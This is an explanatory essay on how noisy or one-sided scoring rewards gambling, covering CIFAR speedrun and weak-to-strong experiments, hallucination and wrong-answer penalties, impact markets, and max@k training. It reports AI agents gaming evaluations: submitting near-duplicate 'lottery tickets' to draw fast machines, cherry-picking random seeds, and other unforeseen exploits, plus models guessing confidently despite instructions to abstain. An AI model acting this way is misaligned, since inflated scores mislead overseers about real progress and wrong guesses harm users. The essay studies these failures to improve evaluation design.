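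Noise can also come from the hardware used for grading. Fulcrum, a group developing a benchmark of AI research skill, describes an example in *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026). Claude Fable 5 had to speed up a program that trains an image classifier to 94% accuracy, starting from the record of 1.98 seconds. Submissions were timed on rented machines, some faster than others, so a submission could score better by landing on a fast one. The scoring system pooled the timings of identical submissions, which should have averaged out the luck. In one run, the agent got around this by submitting copies with trivial differences, which it called "risk-free lottery tickets". In another, it pursued what it called a "machine-lottery" strategy for about 60 rounds.

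The same model also discovered that training on smaller images first cut the time to 1.83 seconds, a 7.6% improvement that held up when Fulcrum ran the program 200 times. The scoring system had shown 22.0%. Most of the difference came from exploits other than the lottery, since choosing fast machines took only about another 2% off the apparent time of the best solution. In its notes, the agent used the word "genuine" only for real changes to the training program, so it seems to have known which gains were real. Fulcrum's impression is that the agent did not regard the other gains as cheating.

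### Anthropic's weak-to-strong researcher

In April 2026, Anthropic, in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, announced a study in which a team of agents far outscored human researchers and also exploited the luck in their own training runs. The problem was *weak-to-strong supervision*, which means training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. It stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems that are more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by how much of the gap between the two models a training method closes:

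score = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 75% using only the teacher's labels scores 0.75. Each percentage point of accuracy gained by luck would add 0.05 to that score.

Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in parallel, each with its own starting direction, and shared their findings and code. Their main task was to train a model to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. They couldn't see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get a score back. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000.

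Some of that score came from cherry-picking random seeds. A *random seed* is a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, an agent trained the model with many seeds, used the best-scoring version to train the next generation, and repeated the process. The agents also found several other ways to raise their scores without doing the intended research, none of which Wen and colleagues had predicted.

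Whether choosing the best seed counts as farming depends on what the principal wants. Different seeds produce different models, and some really are better. For a principal who needs one good model, much of the variation between seeds is task variance, and picking the best is a reasonable search. Wen and colleagues wanted a training method that would work for other people, and a lucky seed doesn't improve the method, so for them the variation between seeds was grader noise.

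Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed the exploits only when the cap was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully but still used the same exploits. This may be partly because the best score expected from luck grows slowly with the number of draws. The best of 100 normally distributed scores averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but the best of ten still averages 1.5.

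Because the agents had used the test data so heavily, Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' ideas on new datasets, which involved checking answers to mathematics and coding problems. They allowed themselves to retune each idea's settings but not to change its method. The best idea worked on both datasets, while the other worked only on mathematics. Lucky seeds therefore cannot explain all of the agents' advantage, although 0.97 is still a heavily selected score.

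In a trial in Anthropic's production training, one of the top-performing ideas improved Claude Sonnet 4 by only half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their implementation was at fault, because they tried only one simple way of extracting the model's preferences.

### Calculation or habit?

In all these cases, farming was a sensible way to raise the score the agents were trying to improve. A reader who replied to Arcadia Impact's post described a case in which it was not. The reader had asked Claude Fable to write a program that redraws pictures using polygons. The agent could submit its program to be scored on a hidden validation set, but the instructions said its true goal was to do well on a separate test set and warned it against overfitting to the validation set. Of the 20 submissions it had to make, the last 13 were variations of the same algorithm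 with different random seeds.

A seed that happens to suit the validation images will barely improve results on unseen ones. An agent calculating how to do best on the test set would have used those submissions to try better algorithms. So the seed farming may have been a habit, perhaps learned in training, where chasing a visible score usually earns reward.

This is weak evidence. It is one person's account of one project, and the agent had to make a set number of submissions, so it may have run out of ideas after seven and filled the rest of its quota with little effort. Fulcrum's runs fit that explanation too. In several of them, the agent finished what it considered the legitimate work, received an automatic message telling it to keep improving, and only then turned to the lottery and other dubious gains. Letting agents stop when they have nothing left to try would be an easy way to find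 out how much of the farming happens only because they are required to continue.

### Inflated scores without a cheat

A search without cheating can produce the same inflated scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this affects their main comparison, in which the agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. The agents' figure for each fault was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is biased upwards even with every cheating attempt removed.

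*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measures how large this bias can get. In its experiments, a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model sees the current instructions and four of its mistakes, then proposes four new versions. The loop scores each version on a small set of questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. Another 600 questions, which play no part in the choice, show how good the instructions really are.

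Hu and Tang wrote down the design and five hypotheses for their main study before the first run. They tested four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each rule and question-set size. The tasks were classifying questions by type, sorting messages from bank customers, and solving school mathematics problems. They also list their departures from the plan, most notably that they wrote the analysis script ten minutes after the start, when 16 of the 336 runs had finished.

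With 16 questions in the selection set, the final score exceeded accuracy on the 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four combinations and narrowly missed significance in the fourth, which involved sorting bank messages. In that combination, the reported gain for loops with 16 questions was 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

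We would expect differences of this size from such short tests. If a set of instructions produces correct answers to half of all possible questions, its score has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points on 16 random questions and about 3 on 256.

The bias here came entirely from keeping the highest scorer, not from an agent exploiting noise in the scores. The model's examples of mistakes came from a separate pool, so it had no information about the selection questions. Regrading on the same 16 questions would not have revealed the bias, because the luck lies in which questions are in the set. Detecting it requires new questions.

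The problem does not go away with newer models or better starting points. Hu and Tang also had a more recent model, Qwen3.5-4B, refine instructions that were already competent. The first four runs of each kind gave these average gains, in percentage points:

| Task | Selection questions | Reported gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question types | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Question types | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
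| Bank messages | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Bank messages | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

Someone who saw only the reported gains would prefer the small question set for both tasks. GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, had the same problem. With 16 validation questions, it reported a gain of 18.8 points on the bank messages, but the real gain was 1.2.

Hu and Tang tried three rules that demand stronger evidence before accepting a change, and none improved the loops overall. The first required a statistically significant improvement. The second shrank each measured gain using a prior from a pilot study, much as Smith and Winkler recommend. The third chose a version on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 questions, the prior-based rule ended 2.1 points below keeping the best scorer, and the split-half rule ended 1.6 points below, though both differences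 could be due to chance. The significance test lost most of the available gain on question types.

A stricter rule rejects real improvements along with lucky ones. The simple rule may also have some built-in protection. Once a lucky version is in place, later versions have to beat its inflated score, which makes the loop less likely to accept further changes. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*. Their results are consistent with lock-in, but they did not isolate it as the cause.

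Correcting the reported gain was easier than improving the loop. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This took about a tenth as much computation as the loop's own 16-question evaluations. The new scores removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is still as large as a typical gain, so confirming an improvement of a few points would take several hundred questions.

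Agents can also build this kind of check into their own work. *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes a team of AI research agents that developed a player for Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an eight-player card game with much chance in its shops and battles. At one point the agents picked the best of many saved versions of the player. Its first-place rate looked 1.2 to 2.1 percentage points higher in the simulated games used to choose it, but was 0.7 points lower in new ones. From then on, the agents released a version only after testing it on random seeds not used to choose it. The player did improve, and its rating against people rose from 6,000 to about 15,000.

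Another, much larger apparent improvement came from leaked information rather than selection. The agents added a search that tried out moves on copies of the current game, and the rate of first-place finishes seemed to rise by 23.6 points. But each copy included the state of the random-number generator, so the search was choosing moves using the actual upcoming shop offers and battle results. When the agents gave every copy fresh random numbers, the gain disappeared (the new estimate was −0.65 ± 1.14 points). Playing more games would not have exposed the error, because the leak affected every game.

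## Can a bet on a real outcome still exploit the evaluation?

An agent can raise its score with bad gambles even if every win the grader records is real and grading the same work again always gives the same score. This can happen when the grader counts wins and ignores losses, as the battery company's judge did when it left out the equipment that the hidden-cost agent ruined.

Let x be what an attempt gains or loses for the company. True value is x itself, but the grader looks only for gains:

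score = x if x is above 0, and 0 otherwise

The agent can choose among three plans:

| Plan | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| A sure gain of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A 20% chance of gaining 10, otherwise nothing | 2 | 2 |
| A 20% chance of gaining 10, otherwise a loss of 10 | 2 | −6 |

Both gambles beat the sure gain on score. The first would still beat it if the score equaled true value, but the second does so only because the grader records a loss of 10 as 0. A gamble that is attractive only because score and true value differ exploits the evaluation, even though its wins are real. Switching to it from the sure gain is a reversal of the kind Skalse and colleagues describe.

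Larger stakes make the exploit more effective because the score counts gains in full but counts every loss as zero. An even chance of gaining or losing 10 has an average true value of 0 and an average score of 5. If the stakes rise to 100, the average true value is still 0 but the average score is 50. A rule that scores negotiators only on the deals they close has a similar flaw, as does one that pays fund managers before their rare, large losses show up.

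### Guessing when wrong answers cost nothing

Most tests of AI models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this grading helps explain why models still *hallucinate*, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of a model that has no idea of someone's birthday but can name a date and be right one time in 365. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses will average 10 right answers and 3,640 wrong ones, for an average score of 10, while a model that admits ignorance will score 0. The guesser has a lottery-style policy, even though the grader made no mistakes.

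For most users a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 to the user, "I don't know" is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs L. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, then

expected score of answering = p

expected true value of answering = p − L(1 − p)

The first is positive whenever p > 0, but the second is positive only when p > L/(1 + L). Guesses with a lower p exploit the test.

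The same algebra gives a remedy. If the test itself deducts L for each wrong answer, score and true value agree. To make answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds some threshold t, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3, and 90% needs 9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 for the 75% threshold.) The test can instead give t points for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. Answering then has the higher expected score when p > t, so the threshold is the same. Some tests combine a penalty with credit for "I don't know". A prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) offers 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher expected score when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or p > 0.7.

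Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues list several exams that use or once used them, including India's JEE and the American SAT. They propose adding penalties to the tests that developers already care about and stating the penalty in each question. They later named such questions *open-rubric*. Stating the penalty matters because no single penalty suits every use. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift.

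### Do models guess because tests reward it?

Right-or-wrong grading gives models an incentive to guess, because any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", whatever the model believes. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks for the 2025 paper and found that nine graded this way. The exception, WildBench, scores replies from 1 to 10, but judging by its instructions, an honest "I don't know" could score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

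The 2026 paper, which appeared in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone. A penalty of one-twelfth of a point per wrong answer would reverse the order, and with a penalty of 1 point both models would have scored higher by answering nothing. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test came from declining to answer. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, it almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

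It is harder to show whether this incentive causes the guessing. OpenAI thinks evaluations contribute to hallucinations only indirectly. Training to predict text already produces false statements about facts that appear rarely in the data, and OpenAI claims that developers then choose among models and methods using scores that favour guessing. Kalai and colleagues tested part of this explanation by having four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but with a penalty of 1 point per error its score would have risen from 0.05 to 0.28.

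When the question stated the scoring rule, the double-check improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero. The zero-penalty gain is less impressive because it came from a different procedure, in which the models used the second answer to pick the better of the two and did not abstain.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer and varied it from 0 to 100 points. At 10 points a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, and at 100 points only if at least 99% confident. The models still answered almost everything, whereas models that guess because they are good test-takers should have stopped when told of the high penalties. Adding an instruction to use their own confidence when deciding changed very little.

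Wang and colleagues also decided for each model when to abstain, by applying the optimal threshold to its stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. The models' stated confidence therefore contained useful information that was not reflected in their own decisions. But all ten scores were still negative, so abstaining every time would have scored higher, and the models were badly overconfident as well as unresponsive to the penalty.

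That complicates a popular reply to the research. The blogger Scott Alexander argues that people should call these errors "shameless guesses", because training rewards right answers and does not punish wrong ones (summarised in *Worth Reading*, 2026). The name fits a model that knows its answer is a long shot, but it fits less well when the model reports 90% confidence in an answer that is usually wrong.

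The four models in the *Nature* study abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not enough, and all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points. The two studies used different questions and mostly different models. Kalai and colleagues also offered credit for abstaining, whereas Wang and colleagues threatened a deduction, though a small check by Kalai and colleagues suggested that this difference matters little. Both sets of results suggest that correcting the rule at test time only partly corrects a model's guessing, which it presumably learned under earlier rules.

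Training can use penalties too, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a fixed penalty teaches only one threshold. A model that learns to answer at 75% confidence will be too cautious for brainstorming and too bold for dosage advice. The paper's method instead trains the model to follow whatever confidence target the prompt gives, and largely preserves its general abilities.

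### Have the tests changed?

Some prominent tests now penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, cites Kalai and colleagues and subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which sets the threshold for answering at 50% confidence. Models have improved on it. Artificial Analysis reported that the highest accuracy in April 2026 was 57%, for GPT-5.5. But *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026) quotes a figure from the same benchmark showing that when GPT-5.5 didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 86% of the time. The lowest such *hallucination rate* in April was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20.

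By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and two Gemini 4 models had hallucination rates of about 4% on the same benchmark. Version 1.1 dropped questions that most models could answer, so easier questions do not explain the gains.

Claude Fable 5.2 also had the highest net score, 67. Since the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, the model must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and given no full answer to the other 9%. That is an excellent record for a user who would accept 50% confidence. But if a user needs 90% confidence, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the same answers score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 per hundred questions. A model that never answered would score 0 and serve that user better, unless Claude Fable 5.2 became more careful when told the stakes.

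The firm's headline index, which combines many benchmarks, now includes both measures. In a November snapshot, Raschka gives the weights as 10% for accuracy on this benchmark and 5% for avoiding hallucinations. This discourages wild guesses, but it can also penalize correct answers. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model did not get right. If Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered another 1% of the questions that it had left blank, its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20. With Raschka's weights, the index would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose 0.14 for hallucination, a net drop of 0.04 points. The plain net score doesn't have this problem.

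Other new rules remove only part of the incentive. Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark that gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. This removes the reward for padding good work with invented support. But an agent that would otherwise submit nothing still has nothing to lose by bluffing, because zero is the lowest score. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time. This is nearly the reverse of best-of-k. A guess that is right half the time would be right in all ten of ten repetitions only about once in a thousand.

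Stating the penalty also makes a test less realistic, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because real users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) instead tests systems that look up documents before answering, and deducts 4 points for each wrong answer without telling them, in order to measure how they behave as sold. A low score on such a test could mean that a system can answer few of the questions correctly, that its confidence is poorly calibrated, or that its makers meant it to answer even when less than 80% confident.

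### Paying only for projects that succeed

The same mismatch can arise in charitable *impact markets*. As Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* explains, founders sell shares in a planned project to investors who hope to make a profit. If the project succeeds, a charitable funder buys the impact from the investors. The funder can wait for results and leave the forecasting to people with money at stake.

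*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (Ofer and Cotton-Barratt, 2022) argues that shares in a project that did serious harm are worth the same as shares in one that achieved nothing. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of success, for which a funder would pay $1 million, and a 90% chance of doing serious harm. Its shares are worth about $100,000 today, even if every investor expects the project to do more harm than good. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worry most about fields where well-meant work can accidentally cause great harm, such as experiments in virology or machine learning.

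Short sellers, who profit when a price falls, cannot correct this. The $100,000 is an accurate forecast of what the funder will pay, so anyone who bets against it loses money on average.

One proposed remedy is for funders to pay no more than the project was worth in expectation when it began. A project that was a bad bet would then earn nothing even if it turned out well. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that funders can apply this rule reliably. Once a risky project has succeeded, hindsight makes it look wiser than it was. Investors also need only one buyer, so a single careless funder can keep the price high even if the others are prudent. A simple form of the rule would also let founders start with a safe project and add the dangerous part later.

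Commenters on the post suggested requiring founders to put up collateral, which a funder would destroy if the project did harm. But the deterrent is limited to the size of the deposit, and a deposit large enough for the worst cases might discourage good projects too. Another commenter warned that traders would move to a rival market with no deposit, though charitable funders might refuse to buy there.

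Insurance comes closer to matching payment with value. In one commenter's example, Bob starts a project with an even chance of saving one life or killing two people, an average loss of half a life. If the funder pays only for success, Bob expects to receive the value of half a life and pay nothing. If he must also insure against the full harm, a fair premium is half the value of two lives, or the value of one life. He now expects to lose the value of half a life, which equals the project's average harm to everyone else, so he has no reason to begin. But he has to buy the policy at the start, when few founders are thinking about selling shares. The insurer must also be able to pay, so insurance can't cover the catastrophes that worried Ofer and Cotton-Barratt most.

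Denis, Dony and Matt, the team building such a market, replied that the risks were real but did not justify giving up. They argued that prize contests and ordinary financial markets have the same mismatch, and that a funder who expects one project in ten to succeed could save nine-tenths of the evaluation work. The comparison shows that societies tolerate some mismatch, but companies can be sued for the damage they do. How much mismatch is tolerable depends on how bad the uncounted losses can get.

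### Is it cheating to follow the published rule?

An agent that gambles in these ways can argue that it followed the scoring rule the principal wrote. Sometimes that is a complete defence. If a quiz tells players to make their best guess, the principal wants them to guess, and the score does not differ from the true value. GPT-5-mini did nothing wrong when it stopped abstaining because it was asked to.

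When the score and the true value differ, the defence is relevant to blame but doesn't reduce the damage. The hidden-cost agent does the company just as much harm whether or not anyone told it to spare the equipment, and its policy is reward hacking either way.

It still matters whether the agent or the rule is to blame, because that determines what needs fixing. If the agent had no way of knowing that the company cared about its furnaces, the rule is at fault, and deducting repair costs from the score should correct the behaviour. If the agent knew and gambled anyway, the deduction will stop this gamble, but the agent will probably take the next one that the rule overlooks.

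A principal can often tell which fault it is dealing with by stating the missing penalty and seeing whether the model's behavior changes. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. No published rule excuses these guesses, since the prompt's only instruction was to stay silent when unsure. The ten models that ignored stated penalties fail the same test. Earlier scoring rules may well have taught them to guess, so the developer shares the fault, but rewriting the current test will not remove the habit. The verdict on a model can also depend on the setting. GPT-5-mini abstained on most SimpleQA questions without being prompted to, yet at high penalties on Humanity's Last Exam, its choice to answer or abstain matched its own stated confidence only 26% of the time.

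An agent's defence of a bet depends on what it knows about the principal's wishes. A scoring rule is usually good evidence of those wishes, but direct knowledge is better. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking gives no numbers, but it is enough to rule out the birthday guess, which would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did less than 1/364 as much harm as a right answer does good. The ranking does not settle whether a model should answer when it is 60% sure. In that case, the agent can reasonably follow a published rule or ask. It can also give the answer with the odds, so that the user can decide whether to rely on it.

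Knowledge helps only if the agent acts on it. In Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's example, every investor knows the project is harmful on average but buys the shares anyway, because the payment depends only on success. For agents like these, the principal has to include the losses in the score.

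## When do research and discovery call for long shots?

In some work, failed attempts cause almost no loss. A company that tries thirty recipes for a battery material can discard the failures and manufacture only the best one. If failures cost nothing and the company will use only one result, the thirty attempts together are worth as much as the best one, and their average hardly matters.

Suppose a safe method always produces a result worth 10, while a risky method produces one worth 100 with probability 5% and otherwise nothing. For a single attempt the safe method is better, with an average of 10 against 5. But the best of k independent risky attempts has an expected value of

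100 × (1 − 0.95^k)

which is 9.75 for two attempts, 14.3 for three and 78.5 for thirty. The best of thirty safe results is still worth 10. So anyone who can afford three attempts and needs only one good result should prefer the risky method. A buyer who will use all thirty results should not, because thirty safe results are worth 300 in total and thirty risky ones are worth 150 on average.

Thirty risky attempts still have a 21% chance of producing nothing, so it is better to replace one of them with a safe attempt. The expected best result is then 79.7.

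The order of the attempts can matter too. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, consider a searcher with two attempts and a safe method that sometimes fails. Suppose the safe method yields 0.5 nine times in ten, and a risky method yields 1 a quarter of the time. The best plan fixed in advance is to use each method once, for an expected best result of 0.59. Starting with the safe method, and trying the risky one only if the safe one works, raises this to 0.61, because a failed gamble doesn't lower the best result so far. Poiani and colleagues prove that in some problems with many attempts, using earlier results to choose the next step raises the expected best by about 24% or more. The searcher needs to remember only the best result so far and the progress of the current attempt.

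### Training for the best attempt

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making its high-scoring behaviour more likely, normally maximises the average score. In the example above it would teach the safe method. Developers who plan to run a model many times and keep the best result can train it on *max@k* instead, which is the expected value of the highest of k scores:

max@k = E[max(R₁, R₂, …, R_k)]

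When every attempt is simply right or wrong, this becomes *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Both formulas leave failures out of the score, like a grader that counts only wins. Here the omission is accurate as long as the principal will discard the failures.

The obvious way to train on max@k is to generate k answers and give all of them the score of the best. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, call the resulting problem *hitchhiking*, because bad answers earn credit for appearing alongside a good one. In their tests this method did worse as k grew. Their remedy is to credit each answer with the amount it would add, on average, to the best of k − 1 others. For right-or-wrong tasks, each correct answer then gets a weight of

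k(1 − p)^(k−1)

which is the rate at which pass@k rises with p. When k is 8, the weight is 5.6 for a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, but only 0.06 for one that it solves half the time. A model that solves a problem half the time already has a 99.6% chance of solving it within eight attempts, so further practice on that problem would gain little. Ordinary training gives both problems a weight of 1.

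Zhang and colleagues trained models with k set to 1, 2, 4 and 8, and each model tended to do best when the test allowed k attempts.

### What a larger k costs

Training for many attempts can make a model worse at getting things right the first time. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, trained two small models on mathematics problems. They compared GRPO, a standard method that maximises the average score, with MaxPO, their own method for max@k, using k = 2. Averaged over five sets of test problems, the models solved these percentages:

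| Model and training | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 40.7 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MaxPO | 39.9 | 56.2 | 74.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO | 22.4 | 38.2 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MaxPO | 21.8 | 38.7 | 65.0 |

Single-attempt accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, while success over 256 attempts rose by 3 to 5 points. When Takashiro and colleagues raised k from 2 to 4 in training, single-attempt accuracy fell further in both models and success over 256 attempts rose further.

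The loss is puzzling at first, because on any one problem pass@k rises whenever p does. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss to the model using the same parameters for every problem. A change that helps with one problem can hurt on another, and pass@k training gives the hard problems more weight.

Suppose a model solves an easy problem 80% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time, for an average of 42.5%. Changing these rates to 70% and 10% lowers the average to 40%. But with ten attempts at each problem, the average chance of at least one success rises from 70% to 83%, because the model solves the hard problem more often and still almost always solves the easy one.

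Many users need the first answer to be right. Barakat and colleagues point out that extra attempts take time and money, and that for some tasks nobody has a reliable way to pick out the correct answer.

It also takes more data to learn which long shots are best. The number of attempts needed to tell two success rates apart is roughly proportional to p(1 − p)/d², where d is the difference between them. Suppose two methods succeed in 1% and 1.1% of attempts. Over 100 attempts, their chances of at least one success are 63.4% and 66.9%, a difference large enough to matter. The formula gives about 9,900 for telling these methods apart, but only about 190 for two methods that succeed in 63.4% and 66.9% of single attempts. In general, if p is about 1/k and d is a small fraction ε of p, the formula gives about k/ε². Poiani and colleagues build on this kind of example to prove that, in the worst case,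 learning a near-optimal policy for the best of k attempts takes about k times as many samples as ordinary reinforcement learning.

Some of the slowness in practice comes simply from small training updates. In maze experiments, *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training reached high scores with k set to 4, 8 or 16, but larger k made each update smaller and improvement slower. With a higher learning rate, training with k = 8 overtook training with k = 4.

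### A dial between the average and the maximum

Another way to favour high scores is the *entropic objective*, which doesn't require a fixed number of attempts. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, write it as

(1/β) × log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the score and β is a number that the developer chooses. Because exponentials grow so quickly, a large β lets the highest scores dominate. As β approaches zero the objective becomes the average score, as β grows it approaches the maximum, and as β becomes very negative it approaches the minimum. The safe method from the opening example is worth 10 at every setting, while the value of the risky one depends heavily on β:

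| β | Value of the risky method |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.5 |
| near 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 8.2 |
| 0.02 | 13.9 |
| 0.1 | 70.1 |
| 1 | 97.0 |

The risky method scores higher than the safe one once β exceeds about 0.014. For small β, the objective is approximately the average plus β/2 times the variance, so variance raises the objective when β is positive and lowers it when β is negative.

But R is the score, not the true value, so a misfire agent that fooled the grader 5% of the time would do as well as the risky method on both this objective and max@k.

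Jiang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a choice among 100 options. The best option pays 1.0, but the policy starts out concentrated on a group of options that pay at most 0.6. Ordinary training and training with β below 4 both stayed at 0.6, while training with β of 4 or more found the best option, though a very large β slowed learning again. (If rewards were on a 100-point scale, the equivalent of a β of 4 would be 0.04.) Every option paid a fixed amount, so the successful policies found the best one by continuing to explore after finding a decent one, not through lucky outcomes.

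When Jiang and colleagues trained language models this way on mathematics, success over many attempts improved and single-attempt accuracy stayed the same or rose. The loss of single-attempt accuracy seen with other methods is therefore not inevitable. Their method may avoid it because the model keeps learning from problems it already solves fairly often, whereas under several pass@k methods it stops.

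### TTT-Discover

A search for a new record is the clearest case for ignoring the average. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, January 2026) presents TTT-Discover, which trains a language model on its own attempts at a single problem. At the end, the researchers keep the best solution and have no further use for the trained model. They note that the model's average score can be very low as long as it sets a new record once.

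In each of a run's 50 rounds, the system picks eight earlier solutions as starting points and makes 64 attempts to improve on each. It favours starting points whose best resulting solution scored highly, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. It then trains the model with the entropic objective, which gives the highest-scoring attempts the most influence.

A fixed β worked poorly because a large β made training unstable early in a run, while a small one gave the attempts nearly equal weights late in the run, when improvements were tiny. TTT-Discover therefore sets β separately for each group of 64 attempts. It raises β until the weights are as far from equal as they would be if the better half of the attempts shared all the weight equally (a KL divergence of log 2 from equal weights). If one attempt succeeds and the other 63 score zero, the success gets about 31% of the weight, compared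 with 1.6% under equal weights, so one lucky result can strongly influence the update without controlling it.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they tried, including some on which they set no record. These are the main results, compared with the best known at the time:

| Problem | Previous best | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
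| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50314 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9591 |
| GPU program, microseconds on an H100 chip (lower is better) | 1,371 | 1,161 |
| Fishing-net programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The system also won a past scheduling contest by a narrow margin and tied the record on two circle-packing problems. On a second GPU task, it did not beat the top human entry by a statistically significant margin, and which of its programs performed best depended on the machine.

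The winning solutions were easier to check than to find. Each solution to the mathematics problems is a function that proves a numerical bound, which anyone can recompute. The mathematician Davide Torlo reviewed the two new records and called the verification straightforward. The GPU contest's official leaderboard timed the program on two types of chip. On the A100, the program was about twice as fast as the best human entry, although the training had used only H100 timings. For the programming contests, the researchers chose their best program using test cases they had generated, then submitted it to the official hidden tests. They trained the single-cell method on data from the pancreas and reported its scores on two other datasets.

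Some of these checks establish less than others. The organisers of the GPU contest noted that the winning program stores numbers at a low precision, which the rules allow but which could cause trouble in full-scale use. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT, wrote that better scores on single-cell benchmarks may not lead to new biological insights. For the mathematics problems, however, recomputing the bound is sufficient.

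To compare with a simpler method, the researchers also let the untrained model make 25,600 independent attempts at each of several problems and kept the best. This lottery reached 0.380906 on the Erdős problem, which also beat the previous record, but its best program for the GPU task took 5,352 microseconds, about four times slower than the best human program.

Reusing earlier solutions accounted for most of the difference on that task. Without reuse, the full training method gave a time of 5,274 microseconds. With reuse, training on the average score gave 1,986, a fixed β gave 1,484 and the adaptive β gave 1,203 (by the researchers' own timing). Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

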